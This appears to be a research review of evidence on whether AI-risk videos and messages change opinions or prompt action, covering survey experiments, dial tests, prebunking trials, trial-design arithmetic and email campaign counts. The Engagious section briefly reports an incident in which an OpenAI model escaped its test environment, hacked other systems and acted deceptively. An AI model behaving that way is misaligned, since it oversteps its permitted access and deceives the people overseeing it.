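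The existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range. That result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. The headlines probably had a small effect, and its size depended on how the question was asked.

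The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and job losses, and found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. Critics of SciShow's sponsored episode made the same complaint. These results weaken it but don't settle it, because a few headlines in a survey can't reproduce months of news coverage.

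*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia were each given one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories built on statistics. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. An alignment video can follow a fictional character or describe a real incident, though it can't show a real victim of human extinction.

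### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to press for AI regulation, tested which messages people thought would move them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey used 18 short written messages, three on each of six themes.

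Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages. They chose which message was the most compelling reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which was the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give every message a high score.

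Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues described it as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

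MaxDiff scores only compare messages with each other, so all 18 might have made people more willing to act, or none might have. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no control group and didn't measure participants' views beforehand. It also relied on people to predict their own behavior. The team's focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions for the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

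Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average considerably. Without it, the theme's score was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might have changed that theme's position too.

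Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI risk. They also have a stake in the result, because Seismic had already argued for campaigning on everyday concerns and another of the paper's authors works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce existential risk.

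### Engagious's dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how much they like each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm concluded that one sequence worked with all four groups: current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then a recent incident, then possible catastrophes, and finally specific regulations.

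The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible.

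A real incident may well be more convincing than an executive's warning, which would fit the finding about vivid stories. But Engagious made other changes between the rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Randomly assigning people to scripts that differ only in the incident would show how much the incident mattered.

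Engagious didn't publish the number of participants or their scores, and it didn't name a client. The firm sells this kind of research, and it rewrote the safety script and then judged the improvement itself. It found the arguments in a rival, optimistic script weak, but a fair comparison would let supporters of each side write and revise their own script.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the same is true of the public, a video could increase support for a policy without changing anyone's mind about existential risk, so people who make videos to win support for regulation may not need to focus on extinction. A survey with questions only about extinction would not measure this effect.

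### From a panel to a feed

Paid participants in a panel watch whatever researchers show them, but on YouTube or TikTok a message has to attract viewers before it can persuade them, and the most persuasive message may not attract the most viewers. In a made-up example, YouTube shows the thumbnails of two videos to a million people each. The video about jobs gets clicks from 2% of them and persuades 6% of its viewers, or 1,200 people. The video about extinction gets clicks from 8% and persuades 3% of its viewers, or 2,400 people. A panel test would favor the jobs video, even though the extinction video persuades twice as many people on YouTube.

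AI in Context's first video drew many views even though it was about Seismic's weakest theme. Those views show that the subject doesn't put everyone off, but not that the video persuaded more people than one about jobs would have.

The videos that people spread may also differ from the ones that change opinions. In *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris*, Petrova (2026) described an experiment with TikTok videos from the 2024 presidential campaign. Trendy clips encouraged sharing, but policy-focused ads did more to improve opinions of Harris, so a creator who judged those videos by shares would have made more of the less persuasive kind.

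### Prebunking videos

Prebunking, also called inoculation, means teaching people about a form of manipulation before they meet it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five animated videos made with Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google. Each lasts about a minute and a half and explains one manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options.

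The researchers first ran six randomised experiments with 6,464 Americans recruited through Prolific. Half watched a prebunking video, and the other half watched a neutral video of similar length, a SciShow episode about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, some of them manipulative.

People who had seen a prebunking video were better at recognising the technique it explained than people who had not, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The videos had less effect on which posts people intended to share, at 0.10 to 0.34 standard deviations, and two of those six effects were not statistically significant.

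The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of roughly 5 cents each, or $48,000 in total. Within 24 hours of the ad, YouTube asked a random 30% of them to identify the technique in a headline. It asked the same questions of similar users who had not seen a video. The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half from each group. Viewers recognised about 5% more of the techniques than non-viewers did. The effect size was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 that the researchers set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

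The effects were much smaller on YouTube than on Prolific. The false-choice video had an effect of 0.68 on Prolific and 0.13 on YouTube, and the video about emotional language had an effect of 0.49 on Prolific and 0.05 on YouTube. Some of the drop may be due to measurement, since one multiple-choice question is a cruder test than ratings of ten posts. The YouTube users also typically answered about 18 hours after seeing the ad, and had not agreed to take part in a study when they saw it.

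The YouTube comparison was also less well controlled than the Prolific one. Viewers could skip the ad, and the treatment group included only people who watched at least 30 seconds of it. The researchers matched the control group to them on demographics, but people who kept watching may already have been more attentive or more interested in the subject. Judging by the published numbers, only about 4% of the viewers YouTube asked gave an answer. Google, which owns YouTube and helped make the videos, also had an interest in the result, though the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and reported missing their own threshold.

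In a later study, *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) examined whether people use the skill when nobody asks them to look for manipulation, and found that inoculation had limited effect. The equivalent risk for alignment videos is that viewers can repeat the argument in a survey but don't think of it when they read about AI or decide how to vote.

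Short videos can affect more than survey answers. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026) reports a field experiment on a proposed security law in China. About 11% of the control group were willing to send the government negative feedback. Videos critical of the law raised that share by 6.6 percentage points, and videos supporting it lowered the share by 4.8 points, which are large changes from 11%. An experiment on alignment videos could offer viewers a similar chance to write to a politician.

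### Video against text

Most randomised tests of AI-risk messages use text, so their relevance to videos depends on how much video adds to a message's persuasive effect. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured this with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips, including political advertisements and popular YouTube videos about Covid-19, in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a detailed transcript of it, or received nothing.

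| Comparison | Political ads | Covid-19 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events shown were real, video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and 0.08 standard deviations is about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Video had a real but small advantage in persuasion, and much of the total effect came from words that people could also have read. Video made almost no difference to whether people wanted to learn more about the subject, although introductory videos often aim to create that interest.

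The depth of a message may matter more than its format. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on foreign policy attitudes, compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with pictures, and a short text. The video did no better than the long text and slightly worse than the long text with pictures, but the video and both long texts did better than the short text on almost every measure. Alignment videos with human presenters and professional animation might do better than an AI-generated one.

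These results support using text experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's as a rough guide to short videos. They are also better evidence about the effect of format than the Existential Risk Observatory's comparison of three videos with seven unrelated articles. But participants had to read the transcripts, and few people would choose to read the transcript of a 34-minute video. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that video might capture more attention than text in a news feed and so reach a wider audience, without being more persuasive in itself.

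### A worked trial of an alignment video

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a 20-minute alignment video changes minds, and would consider a shift of three percentage points worthwhile. Researchers recruit members of the public and randomly assign each person to watch either the alignment video or a neutral one of similar length and style. For a Rational Animations video, the neutral one could be the studio's own film about the Game of Life, cut or extended to the same length.

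The researchers register their main question in advance, which is whether AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Participants answer it 30 days later, in a survey that also covers several other subjects to disguise its purpose. News about AI during the month affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out when the groups are compared. The researchers count everyone who answers the follow-up in their assigned group, even those who stopped watching after a minute. Excluding people who stopped early would mean comparing the most interested viewers of one video with those of the other.

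Assume that half of the control group says yes. This is plausible, since Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. It is also the most demanding assumption, because answers vary most when opinion is evenly split. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

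where p₁ is the share saying yes in the control group and p₂ the share in the alignment group. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. For a rise from 50% to 53%, the answer is 7.84 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350 people.

| Shift from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 |
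| 6 points | 1,080 |
| 3 points | 4,350 |
| 1.5 points | 17,400 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many participants. Typical experiments have far too few participants to detect small shifts reliably. For example, *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested whether personalised AI-written stories make distant policy risks feel closer, had a target of 300 people per group. A trial of that size could reliably detect a shift of about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

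The trial needs 8,700 people across the two groups to answer the follow-up. If 69% do so, as in Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's experiment on opinion articles, the researchers need to recruit about 12,600. This sample is large enough only if the video's effect is still three points after 30 days. If the effect starts at three points and half of it fades by then, the trial needs the sample in the table's last row.

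Asking the same question a week before the video can make the trial cheaper, because researchers can then adjust for what each person already believed. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls by about half, to 2,220 per group, which means recruiting roughly 6,400 people in total. The early question might alert people to the purpose of the study, so it should also appear among questions on other subjects. At an assumed $6 per person for the video and all the surveys, the smaller trial would cost about $38,000 and the larger one $76,000. Either amount is less than the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on creators each month.

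This trial would measure the effect on people paid to watch. To account for people choosing what to watch, researchers could build a page that resembles YouTube and randomly vary whether the alignment video is among the thumbnails. They would compare the opinions of everyone shown one version of the page with those of everyone shown the other, whatever they clicked on. If a fifth of people chose the alignment video and it shifted their opinions by three points, the average shift across everyone shown that page would be 0.6 points. Detecting that would take about 109,000 people per group, almost ten times as many as answered in the YouTube prebunking trial.

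## Actions traced to particular videos

Surveys and experiments can show what viewers think, but many campaigns want viewers to act. Only one AI alignment video appears to have public counts of both its views and the actions that followed. On 30 May 2025, Siliconversations released "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which showed that viewers could email their representatives about AI in 17 seconds using a tool made by ControlAI. Trazzi reported that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, an action rate of at least 2.5%.

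The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions the video as an example of ControlAI's work with creators. ControlAI therefore had an interest in the video doing well, and it was also the organisation best placed to count the emails.

### One request, two results

Trazzi compared the video with ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, which had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many. After talking to people at both organisations, he believed the collaboration had led to many fewer emails. Neither organisation has published the number, but if it was below 2,000, the action rate was less than 0.14%. At Siliconversations' rate, the collaboration would have produced 35,000 emails.

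He attributed the gap to Siliconversations being "relentless" about the request, instead of discussing AI risk in general and leaving a link in the comments.

Almost everyone who watches a video built around a request will hear it, but most viewers of a long explainer leave before a request at the end. If only 20% of the Rational Animations views lasted until the request, the action rate among those 280,000 views would still be below 0.7%, less than a third of Siliconversations' rate. Early departures could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

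The videos also differed in other ways. A title that promises a trick attracts people who expect to be told what to do. Siliconversations was relatively unknown at the time, so regular fans may have made up more of its audience. For this period, ControlAI has reported only messages to American and British lawmakers, so a channel with more viewers in other countries would have had a lower action rate however well it made the request.

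Trazzi's explanation is plausible, but two videos can't separate these causes. In a better test, several channels would each make one video built around the request and one that mentions it only at the end.

### Emails and people

ControlAI has the data to make a larger comparison. ControlAI (2026) reported that between December 2024 and January 2026 it published 14 videos with creators, and that more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers. A later, undated ControlAI page gives a total of over 195,000 messages. Neither source gives the number of messages from each video.

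The totals work out to an average of about five messages per person. Some people may have come back for later campaigns, and one visit can produce several messages. For example, the form on the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your legislator* page sends three messages for each American who uses it, one to their member of the House and one to each of their senators.

If Siliconversations' viewers sent three emails each, about 670 people sent the 2,000 emails, equal to 0.8% of views. If they sent five each, 400 people did, or 0.5%. Both rates are respectable for a YouTube video, but much lower than the 2.5% that one email each would imply.

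The totals also put a rough upper limit on how often ControlAI's other videos led to action. Its two biggest known collaborations had about 3.4 million views between them by April 2026. Even if all 30,000 people had come from those two videos, that would be only 0.9% of views. The real share must be lower, because ControlAI also reaches people in other ways, including a mailing list of more than 200,000 (lgonza, 2026, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*), whose British subscribers alone have sent over 10,000 emails.

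Siliconversations' 2,000 emails are just over 1% of the 160,000. But people who used the tool after watching the video may have joined the mailing list and sent more messages later. A count that stopped soon after the video came out would miss those later messages.

### Videos with no published count

Other videos include requests to viewers, but no one has published the results. AI in Context's first video ends with a section on what to do, and its description links to 80,000 Hours, ControlAI and BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. A career advice video by Robert Miles links to 80,000 Hours' advising service. Trazzi suggested that these organisations check whether their traffic rose after the videos came out.

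Neither 80,000 Hours nor the AI safety course providers BlueDot and Lens Academy appear to have published figures on visits or sign-ups after a particular video. In her retrospective, Messinger offered to look up figures for readers if they were easy to get, so 80,000 Hours may have some click data that nobody has asked for.

Trazzi wrote that an interview with Roman Yampolskiy led "a lot of people" to sign up to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. There is no count of these sign-ups.

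People are also more likely to share impressive results than disappointing ones. Trazzi brought up Siliconversations because its 2.5% rate was unusually high, so that rate is a poor forecast for the next video that asks viewers to email a politician.

### How tracking works

Campaigns usually connect an action to a video with a tagged link. They give each creator a web address ending in a label, such as "?source=channelname". When a viewer clicks the link, the website records the label, and if the viewer then sends an email or joins a course, the site counts that action toward the creator's total.

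A campaign can also create a separate landing page for each video, with an address short enough to say aloud. This helps people watching on a television, who can't easily click a link in the description.

Without either, the campaign can look at timing. Suppose a tool normally sends 50 emails a day, and sends 650, 350 and 150 in the three days after a video comes out. That is 1,000 more than usual, and the video is the likely cause unless the campaign also sent a newsletter that week. Trazzi didn't explain which method, if any, produced the figure of 2,000.

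All three methods miss some people. Someone who watches a video in May and searches for the tool in July arrives without a tag and after the spike has ended. Asking "How did you hear about us?" on the form would catch some of these people, though others will have forgotten. Tagged links also tend to credit only the last video, so Robert Miles gets no credit if someone watches him for five years and then emails a senator through Siliconversations' link.

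Tracking can also give a video too much credit, because some of the people who click would have acted anyway. A PauseAI member who was already planning to write to a politician might use whichever link appeared first. Subtracting the usual number of emails from the number sent just after the video came out partly corrects for this, but the video might only have persuaded people to write in May instead of June. A drop below the usual number after the spike would be a sign of this.

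Measuring the counterfactual effect requires a comparison group. ControlAI could pay YouTube to promote a video in randomly chosen parts of the country, then compare the number of emails sent from those areas and from the rest. ControlAI's tool needs senders' locations to find their representatives, so the count could include people who searched for the tool weeks later as well as those who clicked. The result would apply to people who saw the video as an advertisement, who may be less interested than those who chose to watch it.

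### Comments as a substitute for actions

Outsiders can't see click data, and comments are a poor place to look for signs of action. According to the University of Michigan's *YouTubers love wildlife, but commenters aren’t calling for conservation action* (2026), only 2% of the comments in a study of wildlife videos contained a call to action. Researchers led by Derek Van Berkel examined nearly 25,000 English-language comments on more than 1,750 videos. They labelled 2,778 by hand and used them to train a machine learning model, which classified the rest.

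According to the paper's title, as given in a University of Michigan notice, wildlife content "rarely drives meaningful conservation action". Tubefilter's *YouTube brings awareness to important issues* similarly concluded that YouTube may not be very effective at inspiring action.

However, the study counted comments urging other people to act, such as "Contact your senator", not the actions themselves. A viewer could donate to a wildlife charity without commenting, or tell others to contact their senators without doing so themselves. If everyone who emailed after Siliconversations' video had done so without commenting, this method would have found no effect.

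The researchers also didn't establish whether the videos asked viewers to do anything. According to Faunalytics' *Do Wild Animal Videos Drive Meaningful Conservation Action?*, the people labelling the data noticed some that did, but the software couldn't identify them reliably. Most of the videos had no obvious reason to make a request. Hunting was the most common theme, and conservation videos made up 6% of the sample (about 105 videos) according to Faunalytics, or 9% (about 160) according to Tubefilter.

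The 2% is itself uncertain, because it is hard to train software to recognise a category with so few examples. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of all comments as calls to action, half of those it found would be mistakes. Sabina Tomkins, one of the researchers, compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack and said the team had examined its models closely because of this difficulty.

The 2% therefore can't serve as a benchmark for Siliconversations' 2.5%, which is a share of views. A better comparison is the fundraising drives by YouTubers MrBeast and Mark Rober, which have raised tens of millions of dollars for conservation, according to Tubefilter's article. Those donations are real actions that followed direct requests.

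The study found that calls to action were more common under conservation videos than under others, but conservation groups were largely absent from the comments. Neil Carter, another of the researchers, saw this as untapped potential. People who make alignment videos could easily post a link and answer questions in the comments, although Trazzi's comparison suggests that a link there won't achieve much by itself.

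### What a templated email achieves

Because the email takes only 17 seconds to send, it may be easier to ignore. Legislative staff have often said that personal messages from constituents have the most influence, and mass-produced ones may even do harm. The Future of Life Institute's form lets people edit the message before sending it. A campaign with a similar form could report how many people edited the message, which would be a better sign of effort than the total number sent.

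lgonza gives the only estimate of what ControlAI's emails have achieved, crediting the 10,000 emails from British subscribers with persuading about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the group's statement. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and had 125 signatories by May 2026. By this estimate, each signature took 1,000 to 2,000 emails, and the emails accounted for 4% to 8% of the signatures.

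About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff and did not already support the campaign went on to sign, so 10,000 emails produced about as many signatures as 10 to 20 meetings. This comparison may undervalue the emails, since hearing from constituents might make a politician more willing to accept a meeting.

The estimate doesn't come from a neutral source. lgonza and the article's other author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose these ties, and they would probably have chosen a higher number if they had wanted to exaggerate the value of emails. But they don't explain how they know that the emails, rather than something else, persuaded those politicians.

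If all 2,000 of Siliconversations' emails had gone to British politicians and worked equally well, they would have produced one or two signatures. Many probably went to the United States, where about three-quarters of the people on ControlAI's mailing list live.

Mass letter-writing has accompanied bigger successes. In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed a motion supporting a climate law, or one for about every 485 writers. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. However, signing a motion commits an MP to very little, and the campaign had support that emails about AI don't yet have, since more than 100 organisations backed it and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real.

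A campaign can also ask people for more effort. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a web page for people in Germany and the EU, recommends ControlAI's pre-written message to anyone with only three minutes. For those with more time, it suggests posting a question to a politician on Abgeordnetenwatch, a German website where questions and replies are public. One public answer could matter more than many unread emails, but far fewer viewers would post a question, so a video that asked for this would have a lower action rate.

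### Whether creators should maximise clicks

The founder of Lens Academy has urged creators to judge their work by clicks instead of views, arguing that creators reduce the risk from AI only through what their viewers do. Making viewers very worried doesn't make anyone safer unless they act on it. Views and likes show whether people enjoyed a video, so a creator who tries to maximise them may drift towards popular but useless topics. The founder wants creators to link to something worthwhile and try to increase the number of people who click each month.

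Counting by month allows for videos that make no request but build an audience for those that do. It also helps creators decide where to put a request. For example, asking in the first minute might cut a video's views from 100,000 to 60,000 but raise the share of viewers who click from 0.5% to 1.5%. The video would look less successful on YouTube but get 900 clicks instead of 500.

Lens Academy's founder would rather send viewers to an introductory course than to a petition or donation page, because people may be more likely to keep donating or signing petitions after 25 hours of study. This is plausible, but Lens Academy would benefit from the extra students.

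The founder also suggests starting from worries people already have. A video about deepfakes could link to a quiz on spotting them, which would collect email addresses and lead people towards the topic of existential risk. A short course on which jobs AI will replace could do the same. These links would probably get more clicks than a link to a course on extinction, but people who came for career advice might feel tricked.

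There is a strong case against relying on views, but clicks have a similar weakness. The founder thinks creators can stop counting once they have sent people to a good website. Suppose one video sends 5,000 people to a deepfake quiz, 1% of them start a course and a fifth of those finish it. Another video sends 500 people straight to the course, where 10% start and 40% of those finish. The first video gets ten times as many clicks but leads to only 10 completions, compared with 20 for the second. The founder does warn creators against replacing a difficult but valuable request with an easier one that gets more clicks, but creators would need figures like these to know when they had done that.

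Trazzi proposed a similar measure, which multiplies a channel's views by the share that lead to an action and then adjusts for quality. Multiplying views by actions per view gives the number of actions, so any video without a call to action scores zero. He thought this measure would put Siliconversations at the very top of Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, which had left it out.

He also admitted that this might be short-sighted, because some videos are the first step in a career change that takes years. Abramovitch estimated that people often need one to three years of engagement with such ideas before a major career move. Some people in the field credit Robert Miles's videos with starting their careers, but a monthly count of clicks would have missed nearly all of these people.

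Trazzi's experience shows how hard it is to assign credit. He learned about the *AI 2027* scenario from a podcast, then read it, watched two videos about it and edited clips of interviews with one of its authors. He felt he understood it better each time. If he had then signed up for a course through a link in the second video, that video would have received all the credit.

An easy request could also displace a more valuable one. A video has limited time to persuade viewers to act, and a computer science student who has just emailed a senator may feel that they have done their part. But sending the email could also lead them to do more. ControlAI could find out which is more common by checking how many people who came from Siliconversations' video later sent another message or joined one of its local chapters.

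## Surveys of people in the field and reports to funders

Tracked links miss a student who watches a video and takes a job in AI safety three years later. Asking people already in the field how they got there can identify such cases. Several organisations have done this, and funders and creators sometimes mention career changes in their reports. The answers suggest that some videos have mattered a great deal to a few people, but nobody has a reliable count of such people.

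### An informal poll about Robert Miles

While preparing the cost comparison in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name their favourite AI safety creator or the AI safety YouTubers they watched. He messaged four acquaintances who worked in the field and met the rest over three days in San Francisco, at a venue called Mox and a gathering called Taco Tuesday. By his account, everyone named Robert Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch hadn't expected this from Miles's view counts, so he gave Miles's audience a much higher weight.

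It's hard to express the three people as a percentage because Abramovitch didn't choose people for working in AI safety and hasn't reported how many of the 50 did. Miles's videos recruited 7.5% of that group if it had 40 people, or 30% if it had ten. Abramovitch wrote in the original post that a few people had careers in AI safety "at least partially" because of Miles, but he dropped the qualification when he defended the result in the comments.

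Trazzi thought people remembered Miles for reasons other than his influence. Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and, for about eight years, practically the only one who made videos of himself explaining the subject. Rational Animations has no presenter to remember. The poll also suggests that a presenter helps people remember a channel, because AI in Context was one of the next most common answers and people often named its host, "Aric", instead of the channel. But the channel had released its first full video only that July, so people can remember newcomers as well.

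The phrase "AI safety YouTuber" probably affected the answers as well. Nobody named Dwarkesh Patel, but some respondents may watch him regularly without thinking of him that way. Abramovitch found many of his respondents at Mox, a venue that advertised a fellowship for video creators and listed Patel's podcast first among the projects it wanted more of.

Trazzi also questioned whether a channel's popularity among insiders is much evidence about the rest of its audience. Suppose 3,000 people work in AI safety and all of them have watched Miles, along with a million other people. Insiders then make up 0.3% of his audience, and a poll of insiders gives no information about the other 99.7%. Abramovitch made a better argument for valuing Miles's viewers, which didn't depend on a poll, when he pointed out that many of them came from Computerphile.

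### Larger surveys

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, or seemed likely to. It asked what had most influenced their careers, and each person could list up to four influences in their own words. The table shows some of the answers.

| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
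| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| SERI MATS, a research training program | 6 | 2% |

The published list includes influences named by as few as five people, but it doesn't include Miles or YouTube. If it includes every influence that five or more people named, at most about 1% of respondents put Miles in their top four.

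Coefficient Giving also collected nine people's accounts of how they came to work on AI risk. They mentioned books, friends, student groups and workshops, but no videos. Even Aric Floyd, the host of AI in Context, described searching Google for effective charities, getting invitations from people he knew, and attending a workshop on AI risk in 2022.

These results are compatible with Abramovitch's poll. Someone can think of Miles first when asked about YouTubers and still owe their career to a university group. A teenager who learns about alignment from Miles might also join a student group because of his videos, then credit the group because it felt more decisive. Coefficient Giving counts Miles among the creators whose work has influenced careers, but warns that most people who make such content shouldn't expect to reach many people.

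The way a survey asks about influences can change which ones rank highly. Open Philanthropy ran an earlier version of this survey in 2020. It first asked people to think of anything that had increased the good they could expect to do, and to pick the four most important factors. The 867 answers ranged from medical school to conversations with a particular person, and about 62% didn't fit the categories Open Philanthropy was tracking.

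Later, the same survey showed people a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places and asked how each had affected them. This produced a different ranking from the earlier question. Someone who had half forgotten a video might leave it out of their earlier answer but give it some credit if it appeared on the list.

Open Phil published only the top ten in each ranking because it feared that readers would judge the low scorers more harshly than the evidence justified. Leaving out the rest makes the survey much less useful for studying smaller influences, such as a single YouTube channel.

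The 2024 EA Survey asked people in effective altruism, a movement that has supplied many AI safety workers, how they first heard of the movement. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women named a video other than a TED talk. But some people who found the movement through video may have given other answers. Someone who followed a YouTube sponsorship to 80,000 Hours could have chosen "80,000 Hours", and someone whose friend sent them a video could have chosen "personal contact".

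The survey also came before AI in Context, and more people now find AI safety without going through effective altruism. The next edition could therefore miss many of the channel's recruits. It could also credit some of them to 80,000 Hours as a whole, which runs the channel. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents in 2024 already named the organisation as important in getting them involved. If that share rises, readers won't be able to tell whether the videos are responsible unless the survey lists the channel as a separate option.

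80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers that help the field grow, describes projects such as AI in Context as "often someone's first introduction to the topic", but gives no figure. 80,000 Hours could get one by asking people who apply for its career advice where they first heard about AI risk. It had 9,444 applicants in 2024.

### Who answers and what they remember

A survey that spreads through one creator's audience will make that creator look important. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, its organiser estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from Miles's audience. If the survey had asked people where they first heard about alignment, a very large number would have named Miles, but mainly because so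 many of his viewers took part.

The estimate is also rare evidence of what Miles's viewers do. At least 120 people answered one of the questions, so about 60 or more of his viewers may have cared enough about working in AI safety to fill in a survey about it. They are a tiny fraction of his audience, but his funders hoped to reach people like them.

The EA Survey tested how much recruitment had affected its results. 80,000 Hours had referred 18.5% of the respondents to the survey. Without those respondents, the share who first heard about effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. A survey about YouTube channels could run the same check if it recorded where each person found the survey link.

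Recall bias is another problem. Someone who has worked in AI safety for five years has probably told the story of how they got there many times, and may have settled on a version that features a famous book or a well-known person. They are less likely to remember the 40-second clip that first made them curious. This bias could exaggerate Miles's influence relative to that of lesser-known channels. It could also understate his influence if people remember the conference where they decided to change jobs better than the video that led them to it.

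People may also give a funder the answer it would like. Open Phil didn't make its 2020 survey anonymous, and many of the influences it asked about were organisations it funded. It advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, partly because it couldn't tell whether people were crediting it for the work of its grantees. In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one program or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its role in running the survey may have brought these to mind.

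Surveys of people in the field also leave out everyone who never joined or didn't stay, which causes survivorship bias. Open Phil chose the people it surveyed in 2020 because it expected them to do a lot of good, so it was unlikely to reach people who had drifted away or disliked what they found. Suppose an alarming video brings ten people into AI safety and convinces thirty capable engineers that the subject is silly. A survey of the field could find all ten recruits but none of the engineers, and a creator who relied on it would make more alarming videos.

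People can accurately remember what influenced them and still not know what would have happened without it. The three people who credited Miles might have found the subject a year later through a book, in which case his videos only started their careers a year sooner. One person who told Coefficient Giving her story estimated that having friends at Oxford who cared about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. Those six months led to a summer fellowship, so even a short head start can matter.

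### What creators promise and what they count

Grant reports show what funders hope to get from videos. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* payout report, fund manager Oliver Habryka explained why the fund was giving Miles $60,000. It had given him $39,000 in 2019, when the videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views. By 2020 the average had risen about fivefold, which was the only measured result Habryka cited in his case for renewing the grant.

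Habryka was unsure how much engagement the views represented, but he wouldn't have been surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles's channel. His guess covered everyone who heard about the subject, most of whom would never work on it, so it could be right even though Miles is missing from the published list of career influences in 2023.

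Habryka liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, checked with researchers which ideas needed better explanations, and aimed to interest future researchers. He wasn't funding the videos to reach the largest possible audience, and view counts are a poor test of whether they interest future researchers. If Miles had doubled his views by attracting people who would never consider research, the fund's only quantitative measure would have improved without bringing the fund closer to its goal.

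Recruiting more people wouldn't necessarily have made the grant a success either. Habryka saw at least a 5% chance that rapid growth was bad for the field at the time, because newcomers might spread bad ideas, lack the talent to contribute, or make it harder for researchers to coordinate. He still thought the grant was worthwhile, and trusted Miles to change course if this kind of outreach turned out to be harmful.

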